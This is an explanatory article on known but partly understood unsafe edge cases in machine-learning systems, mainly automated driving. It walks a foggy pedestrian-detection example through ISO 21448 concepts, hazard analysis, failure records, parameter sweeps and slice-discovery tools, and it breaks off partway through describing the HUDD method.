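# Known but partly understood edge cases in safety-critical machine learning, and how teams reduce them

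## What is a known-unsafe edge case, and what does it mean to understand it only partly?

A known-unsafe edge case is a situation in which the developers of a machine-learning system already know that it can behave dangerously. Often they understand the case only partly, meaning they have seen the dangerous behavior a few times but don't yet know why it happens or the full range of conditions in which it occurs. Most of the public evidence on such cases comes from road vehicles, though they also occur in medicine and aviation.

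Suppose a company is testing automated taxis in a coastal city, with safety drivers still behind the wheel. Each car has a pedestrian detector, a neural network that draws boxes around people in camera images. One foggy morning, a driver has to brake because the detector missed a man on a crossing. Engineers replay other foggy recordings and find more misses. Detecting pedestrians in fog is an *edge case*, a situation at or beyond the limits of what the system handles well. Edge cases are often rare, though fog is not rare in this city. A *scenario* is a sequence of events and conditions, such as a car approaching a crossing at 40 km/h, the fog thickening, and a man stepping off the kerb. The car's *known-unsafe area* is the set of all scenarios in which the team knows the car can behave hazardously.

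While it works on the detector, the company could exclude fog from the *operational design domain* (ODD), the places, times, weather and other conditions in which the designers intend the system to operate. This would be an *interim remedy*, a restriction or workaround used until the lasting fix is ready. The company could also add a *runtime monitor*, a component that checks inputs or outputs during operation and triggers a safer response, such as slowing down when visibility drops. Or it could retrain the detector on foggy images and then check for *regressions*, cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The risk that remains after all these measures is the *residual risk*.

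### Unsafe with nothing broken

Nothing in the taxi failed that morning. The camera met its specification, and the software ran as written. Traditional automotive safety engineering looks for faults, so it is poorly suited to cases like this. Its main standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, on the assumption that a car doing what its designers specified is safe.

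A second standard, ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), covers the cases where that assumption is wrong. It defines the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. A *functional insufficiency* is a gap in the specification or a performance limit that can cause hazardous behaviour even though nothing has broken. For example, the specification may omit an uncommon road sign, or a sensor may have a short range. In the fog problem, the specification may have omitted fog, or it may have covered fog and the detector doesn't meet the requirement.

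The boundary between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but it separates them because they need different measures. Engineers can fix a fault by restoring the behaviour they specified, but in the foggy crossing example there is nothing to restore, so they have to change the specification, the function or the conditions of use.

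An insufficiency alone harms nobody. Something in the scenario has to activate it, and that something is the *triggering condition*. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, set out the causal chain for an object detector, and the fog example runs along it as follows:

1. The detector has a functional insufficiency: it finds too few people in low-contrast images.
2. A triggering condition activates it, here a man in a grey coat, at some distance, in fog.
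3. The detector outputs no box where the man stands (a false negative).
4. The car does not brake. This is the hazardous behaviour.
5. The lack of braking is a potential source of harm, a hazard, and because the man is in the car's path it becomes a hazardous event.
6. Harm follows unless someone prevents it, for instance the safety driver.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima add that a single missed frame may be harmless, since the car can make up for it by braking harder a moment later. Harm comes from a pattern of misses, such as too much total time without a detection during the approach. Knowing that the detector misses people in fog therefore does not by itself show that the car is unsafe in fog. They also separate conditions that alter the sensor input from conditions that turn bad behaviour into harm. Fog alters the image, while a slippery road lengthens the stopping distance without affecting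 the image. A condition can also alter the image without causing the miss, as the colour of an obstacle sometimes does. Until someone has tested whether fog causes the misses, it is only what ISO calls a "potential triggering condition".

The chain is weak at step 4. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour", although the definitions of triggering condition and functional insufficiency both depend on it. The standard's diagrams explain hazardous behaviour using those same two terms, so the definitions are circular. They propose defining hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard, and defining a hazard by harm alone. Their definition includes failures to act. In their example, an automated car behind a truck with ice plates on its roof behaves hazardously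 by failing to adjust its distance.

This gap matters in practice for the fog team. Someone has to decide whether braking a third of a second late is hazardous, and the size of the known-unsafe area depends on the threshold they choose. ISO allows acceptance criteria to include physical parameters that mark when a behaviour counts as hazardous. Regulators also rely on the vocabulary. Putze and colleagues note that UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires its assessors to be competent in ISO 21448.

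The wording may change, because a second edition is in preparation. Work on it began on 14 October 2025, according to the *Road vehicles* project page of DIN, the German standards body. ISO's latest catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* lists the new edition at stage 20.20, an early stage, and dates the start of study of a working draft to 3 July 2026. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, which is the source of the definitions of harm and risk, is also under revision, and its vocabulary part was at the working-draft stage in March 2026.

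### The four areas

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios relevant to a system's use by whether the team knows of them and whether they are hazardous. With the taxi's scenarios filled in, the scheme looks like this:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2: a pedestrian crosses in fog | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in clear daylight |
| **Unknown** | Area 3: steam from a manhole hides a cyclist, which nobody has thought to test | Area 4: an untested carnival costume, which the detector handles well |

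The phrase "known unsafe scenarios" for Area 2 comes from ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the predecessor of the current standard. The 2022 edition uses "hazardous" instead of "unsafe".

"Hazardous" here describes how a particular car behaves in the scenario. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian about to step out between parked cars, which is hazardous in the SOTIF sense only if the automated vehicle behaves hazardously in it. The foggy crossing can therefore be in Area 2 for one company and in Area 1 for a competitor with better sensors. It can also move when the software changes. A regression takes a scenario out of Area 1 and, if nobody notices, puts it in Area 3.

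Scenarios are supposed to move from Area 3 (unknown and unsafe) to Area 2 (known and unsafe), and then to Area 1 (known and safe). *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a simulator that runs a navigation system through generated layouts and flags any layout in which the system violates a safety boundary. A flagged layout moves from Area 3 to Area 2 once engineers record it, and to Area 1 once they reduce its risk to an acceptable level. Good testing therefore makes the known-unsafe area grow, so a company with a long list of known weaknesses may simply have looked harder than one with a short list.

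The number of scenarios is a poor guide to danger. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that the size of an area represents how many scenarios it contains, not their risk, which also depends on how probable they are and how severe the harm would be. One foggy crossing on a busy route can pose more risk than a hundred rare scenarios. The standard's emphasis seems to have shifted towards risk as well. In 2019 ISO wanted an argument that Areas 2 and 3 were "sufficiently small", while the 2022 goals, as Reichenbächer and colleagues report them, refer to probabilities and a sufficiently low residual risk.

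### Four questions inside "partly understood"

The diagram has only two rows for knowledge. The foggy crossing enters the "known" row on the first morning, when the team has recorded one near miss and explained nothing, and it is still in that row after two years of study. The diagram doesn't show how many of four questions the team can answer, which changes over those two years.

Understanding an edge case includes knowing which conditions trigger the failure. If the engineers add artificial fog to clear recordings and the misses appear, fog clearly contributes, but it may cause them only in combination with dusk or dark clothing. The standard's definition also allows for several conditions that build up gradually. A team can identify all these conditions without knowing what goes wrong inside the software.

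A team can know what triggers an edge case and why it is dangerous without knowing its cause. In the standard's best-known example, a car ignores a skateboarder. ISO's 2019 text says that the detector recognises the skateboarder as a pedestrian, but the software then rejects the object because its speed is implausible. *PCICF* (2025), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, instead says that the skateboarder moves faster than the walking speeds in the training data. The trigger and the danger are the same in both versions, but the first calls for a change to the plausibility check and the second for different training data. A team that confuses them could spend months on the wrong repair.

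Even within the learned component there are several candidates. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a French industrial and academic working group, lists three errors intrinsic to learning. Let $f$ be the ideal function, which would find every pedestrian.

- Approximation error is the distance between $f$ and the closest function that the chosen type of model can express.
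- Estimation error is the distance between that closest function and the best one obtainable from the training set, which is only a sample of the world.
- Optimisation error is the distance between the best obtainable function and the one that the training procedure actually reached.

Adding foggy images to the training set mainly reduces estimation error. It will do little if the network cannot represent faint outlines or the camera never captured them. Engineers who know the cause of a failure may still not know everything that triggers it. If they establish that the training set lacked low-contrast images, they still have to find out what else lowers contrast on the road, such as spray, smoke or a dirty lens.

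To estimate how often an edge case causes failures, a team can start by measuring the error rate on a *slice*, a subset of inputs that share a describable property. For example, the detector might miss 4 per cent of the people in test images with fog. The number of misses on the road also depends on *exposure*, how often the system meets the scenario in operation. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the standard distinguishes how often a triggering condition occurs from exposure to a scenario in which the hazard can lead to harm, and that the two are generally not independent. If fog comes at dawn, when few people are out, multiplying the yearly average for fog by the yearly average for pedestrians gives the wrong figure for how often they coincide. A team can measure these frequencies without understanding the cause of the failures, so a fleet operator may know its rate of foggy near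 misses quite well but be unable to explain any of them.

A team may know that the detector fails when visibility is 50 metres and works when it is 300, but not where in between the *failure region* ends. The failure region is the range of conditions in which the system fails more often than is acceptable. Its edge may be at 90 metres for a person in a dark coat and 60 for one in a bright coat, and may change again at night. A team can have a correct explanation of the failure and a good estimate of its overall rate, and still not know whether to stop the cars when visibility drops to 150 metres or only when it drops to 60.

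What the team can sensibly do depends on which answers are missing. If it knows the triggers but not the cause, it can keep the cars out of fog, though it cannot predict whether retraining will help. If it knows the cause but not the boundary, it can start retraining but has to guess how much driving to suspend in the meantime. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) divides the work in a similar way, treating identification, modelling, quantification and validation as parts of one process of acquiring knowledge.

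### Whose knowledge is meant

So far, "known" has meant known to the engineers. In *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, Madala and Do (2021) observe that the standards mostly take this viewpoint, and argue that the viewpoints of the vehicle and the machine-learning model inside it also matter. They use "knowledge" to mean roughly what a model's training enables it to recognise or what a vehicle's sensors have picked up.

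What the engineers know, what the model has learned and what the vehicle's sensors detect can all differ. In one of the paper's examples, a lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, registers a pedestrian whom the camera models miss, but the software gives the cameras priority, so the lidar reading has no effect on the driving. In another, a model detects a pedestrian in one frame and loses the same person in the next. Its training was evidently sufficient to find the person, but the engineers may not suspect the flicker until they come across that frame. Models also sometimes generalise correctly to situations that no engineer considered. On the foggy morning, the engineers might know about the weakness, the detector might have been trained without foggy images, and the car might have an unused lidar return from the man on the crossing. Each of these facts suggests a different fix.

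Madala and Do define a "known unknown" in a way that fits partial understanding well. They distinguish direct knowledge, which an observer grasps on seeing a thing, from indirect knowledge, which the observer infers from it. With a known unknown, engineers have a little direct knowledge and no indirect knowledge, so they recognise the failure when they see it but cannot conclude anything from it. The paper's case is conceptual, based on a single running example with no measurements.

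### Unfamiliar inputs, uncertain models and unknown unknowns

Machine learning researchers often treat edge cases as *out-of-distribution* inputs, meaning inputs unlike the model's training data. In *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) define a corner case as an input $x$ with label $y$ for which $P(x, y) \approx 0$ under the distribution of the training data. They note that fog therefore stops being a corner case once the model has trained on it. But fog may still be known-unsafe, since training on foggy images does not guarantee that the detector will find people in them. Their overview also includes "risky" scenarios that were in the training data but could still lead to a collision. Conversely, a car can safely drive past a building unlike any in its training data.

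Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, also ties edge cases to training data. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he defines them as things that are missing or under-represented in that data, however common they are in the world. Including common things is a useful correction, because a failure in ordinary fog is no more excusable when fog was absent from the data. But he also holds that, equipment defects aside, any mistake by an automated vehicle is by definition a case of under-training. He expects objections, and a good one is that this definition settles the cause before anybody has investigated and leaves no place for a faulty specification or a model too limited for the task.

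A model's own uncertainty is different from a team's knowledge of an edge case. Many detectors attach a confidence score to each output, and a runtime monitor can react when the score is low. Madala and Do count such an alarm as a known unknown, but it applies to one car at one moment, whereas the team's record of the fog problem applies to the whole fleet. A model may also be confident in a case the team knows is unsafe. In 2019 ISO asked designers to consider wrong outputs that a subsystem reports with high confidence, and Koopman describes overconfidence on edge cases as a general tendency of machine learning. The problem is worse for the fog detector, because when it misses a person it may produce no box at all, and so no low score to trigger the monitor.

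Unknown unknowns are failures that nobody has anticipated. They lie in Area 3 of the standard's scheme, which the foggy crossing left when the safety driver braked. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, or standardised tests, and classified them by whether people are aware of the risk and whether they understand it. The review suggests that published testing looks little beyond what people have already identified.

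| Class | Meaning in the review | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Verified risks that people actively monitor | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Anticipated behaviours that people do not yet fully understand | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Documented or theoretical problems that people have not identified in practice | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviours that nobody foresaw | 2 |

Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and call the exact counts indicative, but the imbalance is too large for coding errors to explain. Their examples come mostly from language models, so the proportions may not hold for cars. They also found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or only on the share of outcomes in two categories, such as harmful and harmless, and only 36 distinguish degrees of severity. The 33 benchmarks on known unknowns include some that search for new variants of a familiar failure,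 which is close to what the fog team needs to find its boundary. Most benchmarks labeled "known known" test predefined risks with triggers fixed in advance, so the label implies less understanding than it seems to. A standard set of foggy photographs would qualify even if nobody could explain any of the misses on it.

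## How do teams discover and record the weaknesses of a learned system?

In the fog example, the team learned of the weakness because a safety driver had to brake. Engineers could also have predicted it by asking what might stop the car from braking for a pedestrian. ISO 21448 requires both kinds of work. According to the summary in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers must search systematically for insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and define a process for monitoring the system in operation.

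### From a hazard to its triggers

One method ISO suggests for the desk work is *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which grew out of engineer Nancy Leveson's theory of accidents. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a controller gives a wrong command, or none, even though every component may be working. This makes it suitable for analysing the foggy crossing, where nothing had broken.

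Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in the German-language *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied STPA to a self-driving car and added a final step for triggering conditions. Their analysis ran as follows:

1. **Losses and hazards.** They chose one loss, death or injury, and one hazard, the car coming too close to a pedestrian. They then named two ways of driving that produce the hazard: not braking to a standstill for a pedestrian in the car's lane, and steering out of the lane towards a pedestrian nearby.
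2. **Control structure.** They drew a diagram of which part of the car commands which, and what information comes back. Sensors observe the surroundings, a planner sends a trajectory to a motion controller, and the controller commands the brakes and steering. A remote human operator can also send commands.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command they asked what happens if it is missing, is wrong, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or not long enough. This gave 14 unsafe control actions. In one, the motion controller sends no braking command and the car doesn't stop for the pedestrian. They set aside two that involved mistakes by the remote operator.
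4. **Causal scenarios.** For the remaining 12 they asked why each might happen, and arrived at 103 scenarios. For instance, the controller may fail to brake because the car has a poor estimate of its own motion.
5. **Triggering conditions.** They looked for things in the car's surroundings that could set off each scenario, and named the functional insufficiency that connects the two. If the car reacts late because its perception system supplied false information, the trigger might be a low sun, and the insufficiency would be sensors that cope badly with glare.

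Before the last step, they cut the 103 scenarios to 55, mainly by dropping those that involved faults in control hardware or communication networks, which belong under ISO 26262. They linked the remaining 55 to 18 triggering conditions. Some conditions were linked to more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible triggers. A team that sees its car brake late may therefore have a dozen possible causes to consider, even after a careful analysis.

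Before the first test drive, the fog team could have traced "no braking command" back to "the detector reported nobody" and then to "fog" in the same way. The team would then have had a plausible cause, but would not have known how often the detector fails or at what visibility.

STPA also has gaps that applying it more thoroughly won't close. It needs a list of hazards as input, although Graubohm and colleagues point out that several papers present it as a way of finding them. If the analysts forget one kind of dangerous driving in step 1, they also miss every scenario that depends on it. The two kinds in the study don't cover a car that stops for a pedestrian and then pulls away too soon. The study's 18 conditions were also coarse. Where the standard separates rain, sleet, hail, snow and fog, among others, the study had only rainfall, a wet road, a dirty road and a dirty vehicle.

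Earlier critics complained that STPA gives so little guidance that it turns into random brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues disagree, because the search starts from a specific hazard and doesn't depend on one expert's memory. Their answer is fair for steps 3 and 4, which use guide words and a causal model, but step 5 still seems to depend largely on what the analysts can imagine meeting on a road. Graubohm and colleagues leave open how to check that an STPA was thorough, and whether it scales beyond a single hazard.

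### When the controller itself is learned

In the diagram of the taxi, the pedestrian detector is one learned component among mostly conventional ones, so analysts can treat it as a source of information that is sometimes wrong. This approach doesn't work when a single network turns sensor readings directly into movement, because there are no separate commands inside it to examine.

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to such networks when they are trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. It replaces the control diagram with phases of the mission, which for a delivery drone are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. Engineers run the trained network through each phase while varying the sensor noise, the share of the field of view that is blocked (up to half), the wind (up to 40 mph) and the fog (from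 none to the densest setting). They then look for correlations between these conditions and unsafe actions.

This method provides measurements for the suspected triggers, which a desk analysis cannot do. But a correlation doesn't explain the failure, and the search covers only disturbances that somebody thought to vary. Senczyszyn and colleagues say that the method offers no formal guarantees and that people still have to interpret the results.

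STPA is laborious, and language models now help with it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool and finds hazards in it, such as an unlogged model call or a report emailed while validation errors are unresolved. A safety team has to be able to retrace how it reached a conclusion, so a missing log is a defect in the evidence.

### What a search of a trajectory planner found

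*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) applies other methods from the standard to a motorway trajectory planner. Every 50 milliseconds, the planner solves an optimisation problem to choose the car's path for the next six seconds. It is a favourable case for these methods because it isn't a learned component and its designers can read every equation in it.

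The team examined the operational design domain (ODD), the system's architecture, the algorithm, extreme parameter values and triggers that other researchers had published, then listed 40 numbered triggering conditions and 14 functional insufficiencies. One trigger is a stationary obstacle, such as the end of a traffic jam, just beyond the six-second horizon. Above a certain speed the car can't stop in time, so the team caps the speed at the available deceleration multiplied by six seconds. With hard braking at 10 m/s², the cap is 216 km/h. At the lowest road friction in the original ODD, where a car can brake at only about 1.5 m/s², the cap is roughly 32 km/h. Because they know the trigger, the cause and the boundary, they understand this weakness about as fully as possible.

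In another entry, Conrad and Schildbach identify an insufficiency but know of no specific condition that triggers it. The planner's solver may return no path even though one exists, probably for numerical reasons. This is the reverse of the foggy morning, when the team began with a failure they couldn't explain.

Their analysis assumed that the map and the list of surrounding objects were accurate, so it could not reveal a failure like the fog detector's. It also left out the standard's method of drawing triggers from field experience. They considered only pairs of extreme values because there were too many combinations to manage, so they would miss a failure that needs fog, dusk and a dark coat together.

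Many of the 40 conditions are still only candidates, and Conrad and Schildbach call for simulations to confirm them. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023) describes how to do this by running the function with and without the suspected condition, comparing the results, and varying the condition to find the threshold at which it starts to affect performance.

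### Does a mature method exist?

The summary of Wan's (2025) Munich master's thesis, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, states that no mature methodology exists for identifying triggering conditions systematically. It does not compare methods to support this claim. Wan uses the claim to introduce a new tool, which generates candidate triggers from a formal vocabulary of scenarios, insufficiencies and dangerous manoeuvres.

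*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) provides firmer evidence. It covers 51 papers from 2018 to 2023 and finds that the field has no unified criteria for evaluating safety measures, and that many methods are hard to apply in practice or to scale up. STPA, for example, requires experts in modelling control structures, as well as detailed data on insufficiencies and operating scenarios. The review doesn't draw conclusions about triggering conditions in particular.

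Wan's claim therefore looks right in a limited sense. Several methods find sensible candidates, but nobody knows what share of the real triggers any of them finds. Without common criteria, a team also can't show that one method finds more than another.

### Evidence from tests and operation

Teams can check a desk analysis by comparing it with what the system does. Adee (2023) did this for a lidar-based car detector in the doctoral thesis *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*. Experts drew a diagram of what they thought caused missed cars, including occlusion (one object hiding another) and reflections from the road. Adee then flagged test scenes where results that were improbable according to the diagram occurred more often than chance would explain.

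When the experts inspected the flagged scenes, they realised that they had left out traffic density. Adding it as a cause of missed cars reduced the number of flagged scenes by about a quarter, and adding it as a cause of occlusion reduced the number flagged for occlusion by about half. The experts had also suspected that it mattered whether the other car was parked or moving, but adding this factor increased the number of flagged scenes by 29 per cent, so they rejected it.

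**Failed tests** can reveal only what the test data contain. Adee could not settle whether urban roads made a difference, because only 863 data points came from urban roads, compared with 199,645 from highways. Some apparent failures come from labelling errors, which the experts suspected in eight of the flagged scenes. Labelling errors can also hide failures, which could be worse for the fog team. If the people who label foggy images overlook the same faint figures as the detector, the test counts those misses as correct, and software that groups similar failures automatically will leave them out.

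**Human interventions** come closer to real driving. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) examines more than 2,500 disengagements from California's 2021 reports. A disengagement is an occasion when automated driving is switched off during testing. Functional insufficiencies caused disengagements five times as often as faults did. This ratio is probably rough, since companies describe causes in differing detail and the reports are often ambiguous. The researchers also watched over ten hours of public road-test videos and compared the street with the car's display, which in one scene was missing a traffic-light pole.

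An intervention shows that a person was worried, but not necessarily what went wrong. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the car detected and tracked a pedestrian correctly but failed to predict that the person would cross. A note reading "driver braked for pedestrian" would fit both that case and the foggy crossing. If the driver brakes early, nobody finds out whether the car would have braked. Interventions are also least reliable where human and machine share a weakness, as in fog, because a driver who can't see the man won't brake for him. The company also loses this source of information once it removes its safety drivers.

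A car's record of **near misses** depends on what the car detected. One logging rule might save every case of hard braking, and another every pass within a metre of a person. If the detector misses a person and the car passes them without braking hard, neither rule saves the event unless another sensor registered the person.

**Complaints** come from people who noticed something and bothered to report it. Passengers looking at their phones will notice a sudden stop far more readily than a near miss with a pedestrian. The number of complaints therefore measures discomfort more than danger.

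**Reports by outsiders**, such as police officers or schools, can expose behaviour that the company's software treated as normal. This happened when self-driving cars passed stopped school buses. But these reports cover only places where somebody is watching, and outsiders rarely know which software version was running or what the sensors recorded.

None of these sources can reveal a failure in a situation that the fleet has never encountered. A company may have no reports of trouble in fog because its cars have never driven in it. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) proposes, as future work, labelling every stretch of a fleet's logs by the conditions and by which of 21 driving behaviours it includes, so that teams can see what the logs don't cover.

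### A usable record

Once a team has found a weakness, it has to record it in a form that others can use. Graubohm and colleagues tried two existing STPA programs and found them too limited for linking causal scenarios to the rest of the analysis, so they kept their own tables. Other industries need such lists too. For example, US guidance on medical-device software asks manufacturers for a list of unresolved defects.

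A record for the foggy crossing could look like this, with invented details:

| Entry | Foggy crossing |
|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | At 40 km/h the car did not start braking for a man on a crossing. The safety driver stopped it. |
| Suspected trigger | Fog, with a visibility limit somewhere between 50 and 300 metres. Possibly only with dull clothing or at dawn. Not yet confirmed. |
| Evidence | Sensor recording and software version from the incident. Replayed recordings with further misses. The detector misses 4% of people in foggy test images and 1% in clear ones. |
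| Competing explanations | Too few low-contrast training images; a network or camera that cannot pick up faint outlines; moisture on the lens; dim light and not fog; later software that discards a correct detection. |
| Estimated exposure | About 60 hours of fog a year during service, mostly before 9 a.m. Number of pedestrians on crossings in those hours unknown. |
| Interim remedy | No automated driving when visibility is below 300 metres. |
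| Owner | The head of the perception team, by name. A safety manager outside that team must approve closure. |
| Closing test | Approaches to crossings with and without fog, at several visibilities, with separate results for dawn and for dark clothing. The car must stop in time in every group, and cases that the old version handled must still pass. |

A list of competing explanations helps the team avoid choosing a repair before it knows the cause. Each explanation should come with a check that could rule it out. For example, the team can clean the lens and repeat the drive to test whether moisture caused the failure, and inspect the detector's raw output to see whether later software discarded a correct detection. Without the list, the team will probably retrain on foggy images because that is the repair it knows best.

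The evidence saved for a failure should let a colleague reproduce it. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* does this in simulation by keeping each scenario's definition file with a text description and the measured results. A real foggy morning is harder to repeat, so the team needs to save the original sensor data before it is routinely deleted.

Entries can also be too broad. *When and How Severely* (2026), a paper on how driving models behave under sensor noise, argues that a single hazard entry for "sensor noise" is too crude. One noise limit for all situations was stricter than necessary in four of the paper's six scenarios. The paper also notes that two disturbances with the same average error can differ in how often they cause severe changes in driving. An entry headed "fog" would have the same problem, so the entry above concerns pedestrians on crossings.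 Cyclists in fog need their own entry, and perhaps their own visibility limit.

The team should write the test for closing an entry before it starts the repair, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a test that the new version passes. It also has to run the test in the conditions that caused the problem. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) surveys earlier work on performance targets and finds none that examines whether a detector that meets its target in one condition also meets it in another. A good result in rain, or a good average over all weather, is therefore not a reason to close an entry on fog.

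## How does a team work out where a weakness begins and ends?

The record of the foggy crossing puts the detector's visibility limit between 50 and 300 metres, which is too wide a range to act on. If the company stops its cars whenever visibility falls below 300 metres, it loses mornings when they could have driven safely. If it stops them only below 50, it sends them out while the detector is failing. To narrow the range, the team has to map the failure region, including how different conditions combine.

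*A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between detecting edge cases in existing data and generating new ones, for example in simulation. Of the methods below, controlled sweeps and adaptive stress testing generate new cases, while slice discovery and failure clustering sort failures the team already has. Most of the experiments date from 2018 to 2023, and many used small or old networks, so their success rates are out of date. The typical mistakes are still relevant because they follow from how the methods work.

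### Controlled sweeps

In a controlled sweep, engineers vary one or two conditions in steps, hold everything else constant and measure the failure rate at each step. They need a simulator, or clear-weather recordings they can add artificial fog to. They also need to decide beforehand what failure rate they will accept.

Suppose the fog team sweeps over visibility and the distance to a man in a dark coat, with 2,000 images for each combination. These invented figures show the percentage of images in which the detector misses him:

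| Visibility | Man at 15 m | 30 m | 45 m | 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 150 m | 1 | 2 | 8 | 15 |
| 100 m | 2 | 6 | 20 | 38 |
| 60 m | 4 | 26 | 55 | 81 |

The team accepts a miss rate of up to 5 per cent. An engineer who varies one condition at a time from the easiest case sees only the first row and the first column. Distance alone raises the miss rate to 3 per cent and fog alone raises it to 4, so the detector passes both tests. But eight of the nine remaining combinations are over the limit. In the bottom right corner the miss rate is 81 per cent, whereas adding the two separate effects to the starting rate would give a prediction of 6 per cent.

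This is an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one condition depends on another. The thickest fog adds 3 percentage points at 15 metres and 78 at 60 metres. An interaction is likely because light from a more distant object passes through more fog. By one common definition, visibility $V$ is the distance at which an object keeps 5 per cent of its contrast, so at distance $d$ it keeps a share of $0.05^{d/V}$. With a visibility of 60 metres, the man keeps about 47 per cent of his contrast at 15 metres and only 5 per cent at 60. The remaining contrast depends on the ratio $d/V$, which the one-condition tests never raise above a quarter.

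Rahmani and colleagues report a proposal to use "edge case" for the boundary of a single parameter and "corner case" for a combination of otherwise normal values, although the literature often uses the two terms interchangeably.

The team also needs the car's speed to turn the map into a limit on driving. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of half a second needs about 21 metres to stop from 40 km/h, and about 43 metres from 60 km/h. At 40 km/h the 30-metre column applies, and the boundary lies between 100 and 150 metres of visibility. At 60 km/h the boundary lies between 150 and 300 metres. The engineers can then test values within these ranges.

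Sweeps go wrong most easily near the boundary, where a small sample can put a combination of conditions on the wrong side of the limit. If the true miss rate is 5 per cent, a test on 100 images will typically be off by about two percentage points in either direction, compared with half a point for 2,000 images. Artificial fog may also differ from real fog in ways that affect the detector. And the team can't test every combination, because ten conditions with four levels each give more than a million.

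A sweep can also change more parameters than the engineers intend. *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* defines each triggering condition by limits on measurable parameters. In its fuller version, "heavy snow" reduces visibility, restricts the light level to between 1 and 2,000 lux and multiplies road friction by 0.8. For heavy snow at night, the light level is limited to less than 1 lux. If a car performs worse under this condition, the engineers know that the snow matters, but they don't yet know whether the cause was poorer detection or reduced tyre grip. The paper describes the design but gives no results from a sweep.

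### Slice discovery

A sweep only works if the team can name the conditions to vary. Slice discovery is meant for teams that have a pile of errors and no good idea of what they have in common. The best-known early tool is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, tested on photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It needs a trained model, labelled test data and a list of candidate phrases, and it works in three steps:

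1. **Embed.** Domino turns each image into a list of numbers, an *embedding*, using a separate model trained on images paired with text. A foggy photograph and the phrase "a foggy street" should get similar numbers.
2. **Cluster.** It sorts the images into slices whose members have similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same prediction.
3. **Describe.** It averages the embeddings in a slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. For a slice of missed pedestrians, this removes what all pedestrians have in common and ideally leaves something like fog. Domino then picks the phrase that best matches what is left.

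The second step fits a statistical model by maximising

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $S_j$ is membership of slice $j$, and $z_i$, $y_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the embedding, label and prediction for image $i$. The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the errors count. At zero, Domino groups images that look alike, whether or not the model got them right. If $\gamma$ is very large, it groups images with the same type of error even if they look nothing alike. A useful slice, such as foggy crossings where the label says "person" and the model says "nobody", needs a value in between.

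To measure how often this works, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test settings with known weaknesses, such as a subgroup that was rare in the training data or had many wrong labels. Domino found 36 per cent of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the correct name or a synonym in 35 to 41 per cent of settings, depending on the type of weakness.

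In 2022 the best of these tools missed nearly two-thirds of the weaknesses, even though every test contained one. A run that finds no weakness is therefore poor evidence that none exists, and Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that the tool could give a false sense of security. Domino also can't label a condition that is missing from its list of phrases.

### Clustering failures by what happens inside the network

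Domino's embeddings come from an outside model. Another approach groups failures by what the failing network itself responded to. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a tool that does this. HUDD needs access to the network's internals and a set of images on which the network failed.

1. For each failed image, HUDD works backwards from the network's output and calculates how much each neuron contributed to it. The result for one layer is a *heatmap*.
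2. It measures how far apart the heatmaps of every pair of images are.
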